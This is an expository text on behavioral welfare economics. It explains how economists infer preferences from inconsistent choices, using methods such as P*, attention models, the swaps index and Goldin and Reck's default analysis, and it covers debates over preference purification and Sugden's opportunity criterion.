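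When choices are perfectly consistent, removing an unchosen option never changes the choice, so the rule reveals no preferences. An analyst can infer more by making a stronger assumption, such as that the person always considers at least two options. Her choices from pairs then reveal her whole ranking. In the four-menu data, however, those choices form a cycle, so no ranking would fit and the analyst would have to reject the stronger assumption.

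### Beliefs and tastes from bets on a coin

Someone can also consider every option and choose badly because she is wrong about the odds. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows how to recover both her mistaken belief and her preferences from her choices.

Suppose a person can bet on the next flip of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45 percent chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 55 percent chance. If she bets on tails, wants the best chance of winning, and doesn't care which side of the coin she wins on, she must think the probability of tails is above 55 percent.

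To measure her belief exactly, the experimenter offers two bets whose odds depend on a number r between 0 and 1. A bet on tails wins $1 with probability 1 − r if tails comes up, and a bet on heads wins $1 with probability r if heads comes up. The experimenter asks for the highest value of r, called q, at which she would still bet on tails, and then draws r at random. If r is below q, she bets on tails. Otherwise, she bets on heads. If she thinks tails has probability p, betting on tails gives her a p(1 − r) chance of winning, and betting on heads gives her a (1 − p)r chance. The first is larger when r is below p and smaller when r is above p, so she does best by setting q equal to p.

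Suppose she answers 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. An economist could say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin find it far more plausible that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a side becomes more likely when it hasn't come up for a while.

Once the analyst knows her belief, he can interpret her other choices. Suppose that after six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. He can infer that she likes blueberries more, because she chose to get them on the result she thinks is more likely. An economist who attributed her bets to a taste for tails could not infer this.

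The same reasoning recovers Fiona's attitude to risk. Köszegi and Rabin compare Fiona, who believes in the gambler's fallacy, with Giles, who always treats the coin as fair. Giles values a gamble that pays x_h on heads and x_t on tails at 0.5√x_h + 0.5√x_t. Before any flips, Fiona chooses as Giles does. After six heads, she chooses as if the gamble's value were 0.45√x_h + 0.55√x_t, and after six tails she swaps the weights.

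Suppose gamble A pays $9 on heads and $16 on tails, and gamble B pays $17 on heads and $9 on tails.

| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giles | 3.50 | 3.56 | B |
| Fiona, after six heads | 3.55 | 3.51 | A |

B pays 50 cents more on average, and Fiona would take it if she judged the coin correctly. Her bets show that the uneven weights come from her beliefs, and her utility is the same square-root function as Giles's. The analyst can conclude that B is better for her by her own preferences, even though she picks A.

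Fiona picks B before any coin flips but A after a run of heads, so P* applied to all her choices would leave A and B unranked. The analyst excludes her choice of A because by then she misunderstands the coin. Bernheim calls this a good example of model-based inference, and his own method gives the same answer.

This is easy with the coin because everyone knows its true odds and Fiona has no other money depending on the next flip. But an investor who bets that the stock market will fall may expect it to fall, or she may own shares and want the money most if it does. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these explanations.

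### Whether welfare conclusions need a model

The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argue that drawing conclusions about welfare requires a model of how people choose. As Bernheim describes their approach, economists should state a testable model of choice, work out what it implies about welfare, and use those implications unless choice data refute the model. Masatlioglu and colleagues make a similar case using the example of a supermarket.

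Köszegi and Rabin add that everyone must make some assumptions that choices don't test. Like the man who splits a prize to avoid guilt, a person who always chooses cake over a painful death might in theory be happiest if someone imposed the option she rejects. Her behavior doesn't refute this theory, but economists dismiss it because it is absurd. Köszegi and Rabin see no reason why economists can't make other reasonable assumptions, including ones about mistakes.

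Bernheim replies that passing a test is not enough, because rival models may pass it too. This is the problem of identification, which is whether even ideal data would be enough to determine a single answer. Engineers who infer reward functions from behavior face the same problem.

The four-menu data set illustrates his point, because a model in Rubinstein and Salant's 2008 chapter produces exactly these choices without any inattention. The person first eliminates any option that another option on the menu dominates, as when someone booking a hotel rejects one that costs more and has fewer stars than another. She then picks her favorite from the rest. If b dominates c, she eliminates c from {b, c} and from the full menu, and her choices match the data.

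In this model, the options left after the elimination are the ones she considers in the attention model when she ranks c, a, b. The two models differ only in why c drops out. If she overlooks c, she may be missing her favorite. If she rejects c because b is cheaper and has more stars, then b is probably better for her, as P* implies. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that a person's inattention may partly reflect her preferences, but say that an analyst needs a more specific model of her attention to take this into account.

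Manzini and Mariotti encountered the same difficulty with their own model, in which people discard whole categories of options before picking their favorite. They noted that choices alone can't distinguish a simple version of this model from a rival model in which people consider only the options they can justify choosing.

Bernheim doubts that all people decide in the same basic way, an assumption that might lead an economist to favor whichever model fits everyone's choices. He cites evidence that different people show activity in different parts of the brain when making the same decision, and that these differences are related to what they choose.

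### One model, several verdicts

Economists who agree on a model of how people decide can still disagree about welfare. Bernheim imagines that people give each option two scores, s and u. They rule out every option whose u falls below some threshold, then pick the remaining option with the highest s. Norman and Norma, both now economists, accept this model but interpret it differently.

Norman thinks that s measures salience, or how much an option stands out, and that u measures utility, so people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma thinks that s measures utility and u measures salience, so people choose the option they like best among those they notice. Felicity thinks that both scores measure preferences, which people struggle to reconcile.

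Some made-up scores show what follows. Let the threshold for u be 5.

| | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 9 | 3 |
| Salad | 8 | 6 |
| Sandwich | 6 | 9 |

The person rules out the soup and picks the salad. Norman would give her the sandwich, which has the highest u, and Norma would give her the soup, which has the highest s. Felicity can't say which lunch is best without deciding how much each score matters. Observing more lunch choices won't settle their disagreement, because all three economists predict the same choices.

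Other evidence, such as people's reports of how they feel, might help. Norman would have a strong case if these reports rose with u and were unrelated to s. Bernheim expects them to rise with both, because attractive options tend to stand out.

He finds the same problem in the standard model of present bias. The earlier example offered a choice between 4 units now and c units two periods later, with β at 0.5. The long-run criterion treats the extra weight on the present as the error, so it favors waiting whenever c is above 4.

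But the same choices would come from someone who truly prefers to value each period half as much as the one before, but makes the opposite error, worrying too much about the distant future. By that preference, c units two periods away are worth only c/4, so waiting is better for her only if c is above 16. Bernheim doubts that brain scans could show which explanation is right. Activity in one region might indicate temptation, and activity in another might indicate excessive anxiety about the future, but the scan wouldn't show which is the error.

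Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge a similar problem. In one example, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would choose to do so if asked now, but in labor she asks for them. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide. Or perhaps she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan that was right for her, in which case the earlier one is. They think economists can often separate such theories by finding other situations in which the theories predict different behavior. This method doesn't work for Norman and Norma, because the competing theories about them predict the same behavior.

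Bernheim would allow models, but he points out that using one means deciding which choices reflect preferences without distortion and then applying ordinary revealed preference to them. In the four-menu data, an analyst who thinks the person's ranking is c, a, b relies on her choices from {a, b} and {a, c}, where she considers both options. An analyst who thinks it is a, b, c excludes only her choice from {a, c}. Bernheim would accept either set of exclusions if there were evidence for it, and would otherwise apply P* to all four choices.

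This is a good reason to make an analyst defend his model, but it doesn't make P* the more cautious method. Applied to all four choices, P* ranks b above c, while the attention model leaves them unranked. A planner who follows P* because he thinks it serves what she wants is assuming that she considered c before taking b. That assumption about how she decides is stronger than the one Masatlioglu and colleagues make.

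Evidence about what she looked at could settle the matter, and eye-tracking is one suggested way to collect it. If the evidence showed that she considered c before picking b from {b, c}, the attention model would rank b above c, and her full ranking would be a, b, c. If she never looked at c, the analyst would have a reason to exclude that choice, and c could still be her favorite.

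## Statistical ways to resolve conflicting choices

A single contrary choice stops P* from ranking two options, even if the person has chosen the other way a hundred times. Economists who find this too strict but don't trust any one model of how people decide can make an assumption weaker than a full model. They might assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not, or that people unaffected by a default know what they want.

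### Counting the options passed over

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. For each ranking she might have, the analyst goes through her choices and counts the options on the menu that the ranking puts above the one she picked. Each of these is a swap, because it would have to trade places with the option she picked for the ranking to explain her choice. The analyst weights each count by how often the choice occurs and adds up the results. The ranking with the lowest total is the swaps preference, and its total is the swaps index:

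I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) · |{x in A : x P a}|,

where P is a ranking, f(A, a) is the share of her decisions in which she faced menu A and picked a, and the vertical bars stand for the number of options in the set. The index is zero if a single ranking explains every choice.

The four-menu data set has three options, which can be ranked in six ways. The middle columns of the table give the swaps each ranking needs for each choice.

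| Ranking | a from {a, b} | b from {b, c} | c from {a, c} | a from {a, b, c} | Total, each menu once | Total, uneven menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 95 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 55 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 60 |

If the person faces each menu equally often, the winning ranking is a, b, c, with one swap in four decisions. It keeps both comparisons in P*, a above b and b above c, and also places a above c, a pair that P* does not rank.

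In the last column, she makes 100 decisions, 45 each from {a, b} and {a, c} and only 5 each from the other two menus. She picks the same option from each menu as before, but the ranking with the fewest swaps is now c, a, b, with 10. This ranking puts c above b, whereas P* puts b above c because she never chose c when b was available. P* compares b and c using only the menus that contain both, which she rarely sees. The swaps index also uses her many choices of c over a and of a over b, which together suggest that c is better than b. Apesteguia and Ballester use this pattern of choices, with different letters, to show that the two methods can contradict each other.

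The analyst should consider where the frequencies come from, because the swaps preference depends on them. If a shop stops stocking b for a few months, the person will face {a, c} more often, and her swaps preference may change even though her tastes have not.

The swaps index also counts the better options a person passed over without measuring how much better they were. Choosing the fourth-best of forty nearly identical yogurts counts as three swaps, while choosing the worse of two surgeons counts as one. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, apart from changes of scale, the index is the only measure with seven properties they consider desirable. One of these is that relabeling the options makes no difference, which rules out giving the choice of surgeon more weight. They also offer versions without this property for analysts who know more about the options.

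Counting swaps distinguishes small lapses from large ones better than counting the choices that don't fit. Apesteguia and Ballester apply the swaps index to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy were perfectly consistent. One of the others made only two choices that don't fit, but those choices account for five swaps. Another made three, each of which needs only one swap. The first participant is therefore more consistent than the second by the number of choices that don't fit, but less consistent by the swaps index. Across all the inconsistent participants, though, the two measures produced almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

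### When the more frequent choice is the better one

Instead of a model, this approach uses the assumption that if x is really better for the person than y, she picks x more often than y across all the decisions in which both are available. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that if this holds for every pair and she faces every menu at least some of the time, the swaps preference is her true ranking.

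The proof uses the fact that any wrong ranking has two neighboring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the total only for decisions in which both were available and the person picked one of them. By assumption, she picked the better one more often, so the exchange lowers the total. The analyst can repeat such exchanges until he reaches the true ranking, which therefore has the lowest total.

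Several common models of error satisfy the assumption. In one, the person's valuation of each option includes a random error. In another, she usually picks the best option but occasionally picks one of the others at random. In a third, choosing accurately takes effort, and she weighs that effort against what she would lose by choosing badly. An analyst who believes one of these models is right can use the swaps index without knowing which.

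But no ranking satisfies the assumption in the 100 decisions above. She chose c over a by 45 to 5, a over b by 50 to 0, and b over c by 5 to 0, so her choices form a cycle. The ranking c, a, b is the closest to her choices, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is what she wants. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that a low index should make the analyst more confident in the swaps preference. Here the index falls from 0.25 with even menus to 0.10 with uneven ones, so by that standard the analyst should trust the ranking from the uneven menus more, even though it contradicts P*.

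The assumption also fails when people overlook good options. Suppose a shopper prefers a bakery's loaf to the supermarket's own but notices the bakery's loaf on only one visit in five. She buys the supermarket's loaf on 80 visits out of 100. The swaps index then favors the supermarket's loaf, because ranking it first takes 20 swaps and her true ranking takes 80. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge this problem and suggest giving different pairs of options different weights, but the analyst would need to know which loaf is easy to miss to choose those weights. Lu (2023) extends the index to people dividing a budget among goods and also finds that it recovers true preferences under some models of error, while other models violate the condition it needs.

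### Comparing options through a third

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from comparisons that may not fit into a ranking and keeps those that other comparisons support. His rule counts x as at least as good as y if two things hold for every option z:

- If y is at least as good as z in the original comparisons, so is x.
- If z is at least as good as x in the original comparisons, z is also at least as good as y.

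Suppose someone likes sweet tea but can't taste a difference of one spoonful of sugar. She picks 3 spoonfuls over 1, but is indifferent between 1 and 2, and between 2 and 3. The rule ranks 3 above 2 because she picks 3 over 1 but is indifferent between 2 and 1. It ranks 2 above 1 because she is indifferent between 2 and 3 but picks 3 over 1. The analyst recovers her whole ranking, including differences she can't taste.

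Nishimura shows that this is the only rule with a set of properties that he considers sensible. It assumes that the person has a transitive preference, and that a comparison can be trusted only if it agrees with how both options fare against everything else. In the four-menu data, a and c tie, because the person picks each of them once when the other is available. The rule puts a above c, since a beats b and c loses to b. It ranks no other pair, not even a above b, because c ties with a but loses to b. P* ranks the other two pairs but not a and c.

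*Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (Green and Hojman, 2007) instead assumes that a person holds several conflicting preferences at once and that each choice is a compromise among them. Many sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so Green and Hojman consider all of these sets and calculate upper and lower limits on how much a change helps or harms the person. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that the resulting welfare relation is the same as P*. This gives P* a second justification, for people who think that inner conflict explains inconsistent choices, but it doesn't let an analyst rank more pairs.

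### People whom the default does not move

All these methods need many choices from each person. An employer's records usually show one, such as whether a worker joined the pension plan under the default in force when she was hired. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, show how to learn about preferences from such records. They call a person consistent if she would choose the same option under either frame. Their method rests on four assumptions:

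1. The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
2. Which frame people face is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a coin flip decides it.
3. Consistent people prefer what they choose.
4. The frame pushes everyone whom it affects in the same direction.

Suppose 50 percent of workers enroll when they have to sign up, and 90 percent stay enrolled when enrollment is automatic. The 50 percent who signed up acted against the default, so by the fourth assumption they would also have stayed in under automatic enrollment. Likewise, the 10 percent who left the plan would not have signed up for it. By the second assumption, the workers facing each default are alike, so the analyst can add these shares. Thus 60 percent of workers are consistent, and 50/60, or 83 percent, of those prefer to enroll.

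If Y₀ is the share enrolling when they have to sign up and Y₁ the share enrolling when they have to opt out, then

share consistent = Y₀ + (1 − Y₁)

share of consistent people who prefer enrollment = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

If the analyst could observe each worker under both defaults, P* would give the same result. Enrolling would rank above not enrolling for 50 percent of workers and below it for 10 percent, and the two would be unranked for the remaining 40 percent. Goldin and Reck obtain these shares without observing anyone choose twice.

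The fourth assumption fails if some workers are contrary and always reject the default. At most 10 percent of workers could be contrary, since only 10 percent left the plan. If 10 percent were, 40 percent of workers would enroll under both defaults and none would stay out under both, so every consistent worker would prefer enrollment. Contrary workers always pull the estimate toward one half, because the analyst mistakes equal numbers of them for consistent enrollers and consistent refusers. The true share of consistent workers who prefer enrollment is therefore at least 83 percent.

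### The other 40 percent

Changing the default affects only the inconsistent workers, so an employer choosing a default most needs to know whether those workers want to enroll. The data don't show this. The share of all workers who want to enroll is 50 percent if none of the inconsistent workers do and 90 percent if all of them do. Allowing for contrary workers, who choose the opposite of the default, widens the range to between 40 and 100 percent. Most workers could therefore be better off outside the plan even though at least half enroll under either default.

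To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume how consistency is related to preferences. The simplest assumption is that they are unrelated, so 83 percent of inconsistent workers prefer enrollment, the same share as among consistent workers. A more careful analyst can apply this assumption separately to groups of similar workers. Suppose half the workers are well paid, and 70 percent of them enroll when they have to sign up themselves, compared with 30 percent of low-paid workers. In both groups, 90 percent stay in when enrolled automatically. Then 87.5 percent of consistent well-paid workers prefer enrollment, compared with 75 percent of consistent low-paid workers. Three-quarters of inconsistent workers are low-paid, so the estimated share of inconsistent workers who prefer enrollment falls from 83 to 78 percent.

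Goldin and Reck also propose using anything that changes how easily a frame sways people without changing what they want, such as time pressure or a simpler form. In their made-up example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when it has to ask permission, and 65 percent do when they have to object. Under conditions that make people less prone to follow the default, the figures are 45 and 50 percent. The share of customers who choose consistently rises from 75 to 95 percent, while the share who consistently allow the use of their data rises only from 40 to 45 percent. So of the 20 percent who became consistent, only a quarter want to share their data. This is evidence about what people who follow defaults want, though the 5 percent who still follow the default may have different preferences.

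Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees automatically in April 1998. Enrollment was 49.1 percent under the old policy and 85.9 percent under the new one. Employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics, which supports the assumption that hire date was unrelated to preferences. The method implies that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent and that 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll. The estimate for the remaining employees depends on which further assumption the analyst makes.

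| Assumption | Inconsistent employees who prefer to enroll | All employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| Some employees may reject any default | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| The default pushes everyone the same way | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| The same, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enroll as others | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| The same, and employees of similar pay, age, sex and race have similar preferences | 70.9% | 75.0% |
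| The same, and employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The first two rows rely on the fewest assumptions but don't settle whether a majority of employees wanted to be in the plan. Goldin and Reck find the third row's assumption plausible because groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred enrollment. The last two rows give single figures, but their estimates for inconsistent employees differ by almost 15 points. Both fit the enrollment records, so the analyst again has to choose between explanations of why people follow defaults.

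### Frequent and consistent mistakes

These methods don't account for whether people understood what they were choosing. Suppose Norma chooses between the red and yellow boxes ten times. Nine times she forgets that the yellow box holds pears and takes it. The other time, she looks inside before choosing and takes the red box. The swaps index ranks the yellow box first, since that requires only one swap, and so treats her only informed choice as the error. P* leaves the boxes unranked, which gives no guidance but avoids ranking the pears first.

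People who choose the same option under both defaults can still be mistaken. Goldin and Reck give the example of a person with present bias who gives later payoffs half the weight of immediate ones (β = 0.5). She takes 4 units now over 6 later, whichever is the default. Their method treats her as preferring the 4 units, although the 6 are better for her by the long-run criterion. They accept that the method removes only errors caused by the frame under study. It would also miss the error of a worker who stays out of a pension plan under both defaults because he underestimates compound interest.

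In the model behind the last row of the table, people follow the default because little is at stake for them, and they may understand the plan as well as those who resist it. People who resist a default have therefore not necessarily thought harder about the decision.

At the insurance firm, most consistent employees who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enroll. They may have been too focused on the present, or they may have expected to leave within two years and lose the employer's contributions. Goldin and Reck find that the groups least likely to prefer enrollment were also the least likely to stay for two years, and take this as a sign that the choices reflected sensible expectations. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't rule out too much focus on the present, since people with that focus may also change jobs more often.

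Earlier studies that Goldin and Reck cite identified experts by their occupation or experience and used their choices as a guide for everyone else. The experts' background is a reason to think they are well informed, but they may want different things from other people. An analyst could also question the employees about the plan, as Bernheim proposes, and exclude those who misunderstand it before applying the estimator.

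## Whether people have preferences for choices to reveal

Many methods for resolving conflicting choices assume that a person has a preference that her choices reveal imperfectly. Apesteguia and Ballester look for her true ranking, for instance, and Köszegi and Rabin work out which gamble Fiona would pick if she judged the coin correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no such preference behind many choice reversals.

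One example is an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others first received a mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups had the same options, a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Being handed the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

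The usual response to such cases is to treat the reversal as a mistake and work out what the person would have chosen without it, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, call decisions bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that purification works only if people are like that, and that psychology gives no reason to think they are, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing in this inner agent.

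### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Suppose Joe takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter and fruit when it puts fruit there. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there is no known formula for how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasoning doesn't settle the question, he can take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of logic, so his choices can change with the placement of the food, as Joe's do.

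If we required a rational person to rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to settle on an arbitrary ranking, and we would have no reason to think that Joe already has the same ranking.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has chosen badly, because a cheaper one is better whatever she thinks of it. There is no similar way to rank cake and fruit independently of what the chooser thinks of them.

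They find the same difficulty in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risk. The table describes four gambles, each decided by drawing one of 100 lottery tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. This violates expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has zero utility, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 implies

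0.11·u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000),

and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 implies the reverse.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory, initially had these preferences too. Then he set the gambles out as numbered tickets and saw that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. He asked whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, decided he would not, and switched to gamble 3. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had introduced a third choice and trusted his inclination in it more than his inclinations in the other two. Nothing shows that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

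Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker have proposed a statistical correction for inconsistent choices. Their example is a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. In their model, people give more weight to a fall in the chance of winning from 100 to 99 percent than to a fall from 11 to 10 percent. They treat this as a bias and recalculate the patient's preferences using the actual probabilities.

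Fiona's bets showed that she was wrong about the coin, but people who make the Allais choices have been told the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. Infante and colleagues therefore see no error to correct. They would let the doctor use the method to turn messy answers into usable preferences, which they call regularization, as long as nobody claims that the patient had those preferences all along.

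### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman defines a preference as the ranking a person reaches after considering everything she thinks relevant. He uses preferences as evidence of what makes a life go well, once the analyst has removed mistakes and distortions, but he doesn't think a good life consists in satisfying them.

He replied that the critique was convincing only where it repeated two familiar worries, that purified preferences are hard to discover and that acting on them may fail to respect people's autonomy. He argued that we can tell that fruit is better for Joe without imagining a rational agent inside him. Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, which suggests that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. We ordinarily judge what is good for a friend in this way, and doing so seems to require no theory of perfect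 reasoning.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in ‘On the Econ within’, answer by adding that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror, but he would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask. Bernheim and Rangel found the same regress when they considered letting people choose between their own choices.

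Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other. Asking people to choose and asking them to name a price both seem unbiased, so it isn't clear which one reveals their preference.

Hausman's argument holds for some people. If Joe regretted the cake even while holding it at the counter, his judgment would be the same in both settings, and we would have good reason to say he prefers fruit. Whether a person has a settled preference is therefore partly a question of fact, and the answer can differ from one choice to the next. The critique succeeds against economists who assume that people have a settled preference whenever their choices reverse.

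*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defense of purification, based on the difference between procedural rationality, which is about how people reason, and structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would be coherent without claiming that anything in Joe's head produces them. This avoids assuming an inner rational agent, but coherence alone may not settle what Joe prefers, just as a student could consistently value the mug at either $3 or $7.

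### Judgments made when someone asks

Bernheim shares the critics' doubts about true preferences. He describes being troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He thinks people combine such feelings into a single judgment only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. Psychologists call this constructed preference. The weight of each feeling may depend on what the situation brings to mind, so even a person who understands her options perfectly may judge them differently on different occasions.

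Bernheim argues that a planner should defer to judgments Norma makes up on the spot because she and the planner are doing the same job. The planner has to select something for her benefit, and when she chooses for herself, she weighs the different parts of her experience for that same purpose. When she answers a survey, her purpose is instead to find words that answer the question.

This is a good reason to prefer choices to survey answers, but it doesn't explain why the planner should defer to a judgment that another frame would have reversed. Bernheim has to justify that with his earlier reasons for deference, that it is Norma's life and that only she has direct access to her feelings. Both reasons still apply if her feelings have no fixed total, but the planner can then no longer treat her choice in one frame as evidence of a preference that holds in every other.

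Correcting mistakes also becomes harder, because Bernheim's test for a mistake depends on what the person would have chosen if she had understood her options. If people construct their judgments, that choice may depend on how she came to understand them. Norman saves 8 percent of his income after a neutral adviser explains the consequences. A second adviser might present the same facts in another order, and Norman might then choose to save 10 percent. Neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, so both count, and P* may leave the two savings rates unranked.

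A planner can therefore still defer to people who lack stable preferences, though deference may settle fewer questions, depending on how much people's judgments vary in practice. The students in the anchoring experiment mostly agreed on which products were better, so a planner could defer to them about that while remaining unsure what any product is worth.

Infante and colleagues extend their criticism to Bernheim and Rangel. They call P* rather unhelpful when every choice counts, and they regard excluding suspect choices as another form of purification. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends P* against this charge, although she agrees with much of the critique. She argues that economists who look for hidden preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are already in people's minds, every anomalous choice goes against the chooser's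 own judgment, which is hard to believe of the Allais choices. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may be irrelevant to what people want now. A person might no longer want to read if she knew everything, but that doesn't tell us whether a book would be good for her today.

Thoma's way out is to look at the desires that people start from when they form preferences. Suppose a customer wants a snack that is healthy, tasty and cheap, and the cafeteria sells three:

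- a healthy, tasty snack that is expensive
- a tasty, cheap snack that is unhealthy
- a healthy, cheap snack that is bland

The planner can judge her choices by her own desires. If she buys the expensive snack because she misread the price, she has made a mistake by that standard. But her desires may be too vague to determine which snack is best overall. If she then takes whichever is at eye level, she isn't necessarily making a mistake, and P* correctly leaves the three snacks unranked. On this view, P* summarizes what her choices show about how well each option serves her desires, and it doesn't have to describe a ranking in her head.

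In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) adds that the mental states behind choices usually concern particular aspects of the options rather than whole bundles of goods. This seems right for choosing snacks, but someone who has spent a month comparing three apartments may well have ranked them before signing a lease.

Better psychology would not end the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about values. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, separate two principles that standard economics does not distinguish. The first, consumer sovereignty, is that the better option in any context is the one the person chooses there. The second, normative context-independence, is that features such as being handed the mug first can't change which option is better for her. Both principles hold when the context doesn't affect people's choices. But if a student who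 has been given a mug would keep it rather than sell it for $5, and without one would take $5 rather than a mug, the economist has to give up one of the principles.

### Valuing the menu

Sugden's alternative is to rank menus instead of the options on them. Under his opportunity criterion, a person is better off when she gains options without losing any. The economist doesn't have to know what she prefers, or whether she has preferences at all.

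The criterion reflects a different view of whom economists are advising. Most welfare economists imagine a planner who wants to do people good. Sugden addresses the citizens themselves, and asks which arrangements each could accept as in her own interest. Infante and colleagues compare public officials to agents whom citizens employ. Someone who knows that her choices depend on how a shop displays its goods may still want her agents to respect those choices. Joe, for example, can want both cake and fruit to be available without knowing which he will feel like eating.

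But most policies add some options and remove others. As Thoma points out, Sugden's book gives no way to compare two menus unless one contains everything on the other. In the earlier example, a woman with $20 can buy wine at $1 a glass. If a tax raises the price to $2 and the government gives her $6 in return, she can keep $26 instead of $20 by buying no wine, but she can buy at most 13 glasses instead of 20. Neither menu contains the other, so the criterion can't rank them.

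P* can rank the outcomes in this case. Her utility was √y + d√z, where y is dollars, z is glasses of wine, and d is the anchor, which ranges from 1 to 3. At the lowest anchor, she used to buy 10 glasses and keep $10, and she now buys 4 and keeps $18.

| Purchase | Utility at d = 1 | Utility at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tax: $10 and 10 glasses | 6.32 | 12.65 |
| After the tax: $18 and 4 glasses | 6.24 | 10.24 |

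The old purchase is better at both ends of the range, so it is better in every frame. Giving up on comparing options can therefore discard information that conflicting choices still provide.

The criterion is also of little help in choosing retirement defaults. If opting out is free, changing the default leaves people's options the same, even though it may change how much thousands of them save. An Amsterdam employee who wants her fruit order to be final presents a different problem, because holding her to it would remove an option she will want later.

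In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare in his contractarian approach. He also extends a version of the criterion for people who interact so that it allows more comparisons. *Taking psychology seriously*, which draws on a theory of human motivation, calls his proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it still takes too little from psychology.

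### Asking people how they feel

If choices are an unreliable guide to well-being, economists could try to measure well-being itself. Kahneman, Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argued for this in 1997. They distinguished between the utility that economists infer from choices and experienced utility, the pleasure or pain people feel. In their theory, an analyst rates how good or bad each moment is and adds up the ratings over time. Other researchers ask people how happy they are or how satisfied they are with their lives.

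Supporters argue that people generally know how they feel and are willing to say, and that a survey answer is as observable as a purchase. They also point out that these answers correlate with choices and physical measurements. Bernheim accepts that the answers are informative, but he doesn't think they should define welfare.

One of Bernheim's objections concerns what people mean by words like "happy". In his example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. What she calls "happy" doesn't include everything she cares about. Bernheim imagines that she learned the word from parents who used it whenever she smiled.

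Asking about life satisfaction covers more of what matters to her, but it doesn't ensure she gives each part the right weight. If her parents called her satisfied whenever she finished a difficult task, she may associate the word with achievement. She could then say soda would give her more satisfaction, because refusing wine takes willpower, and still think she would be better off with the wine.

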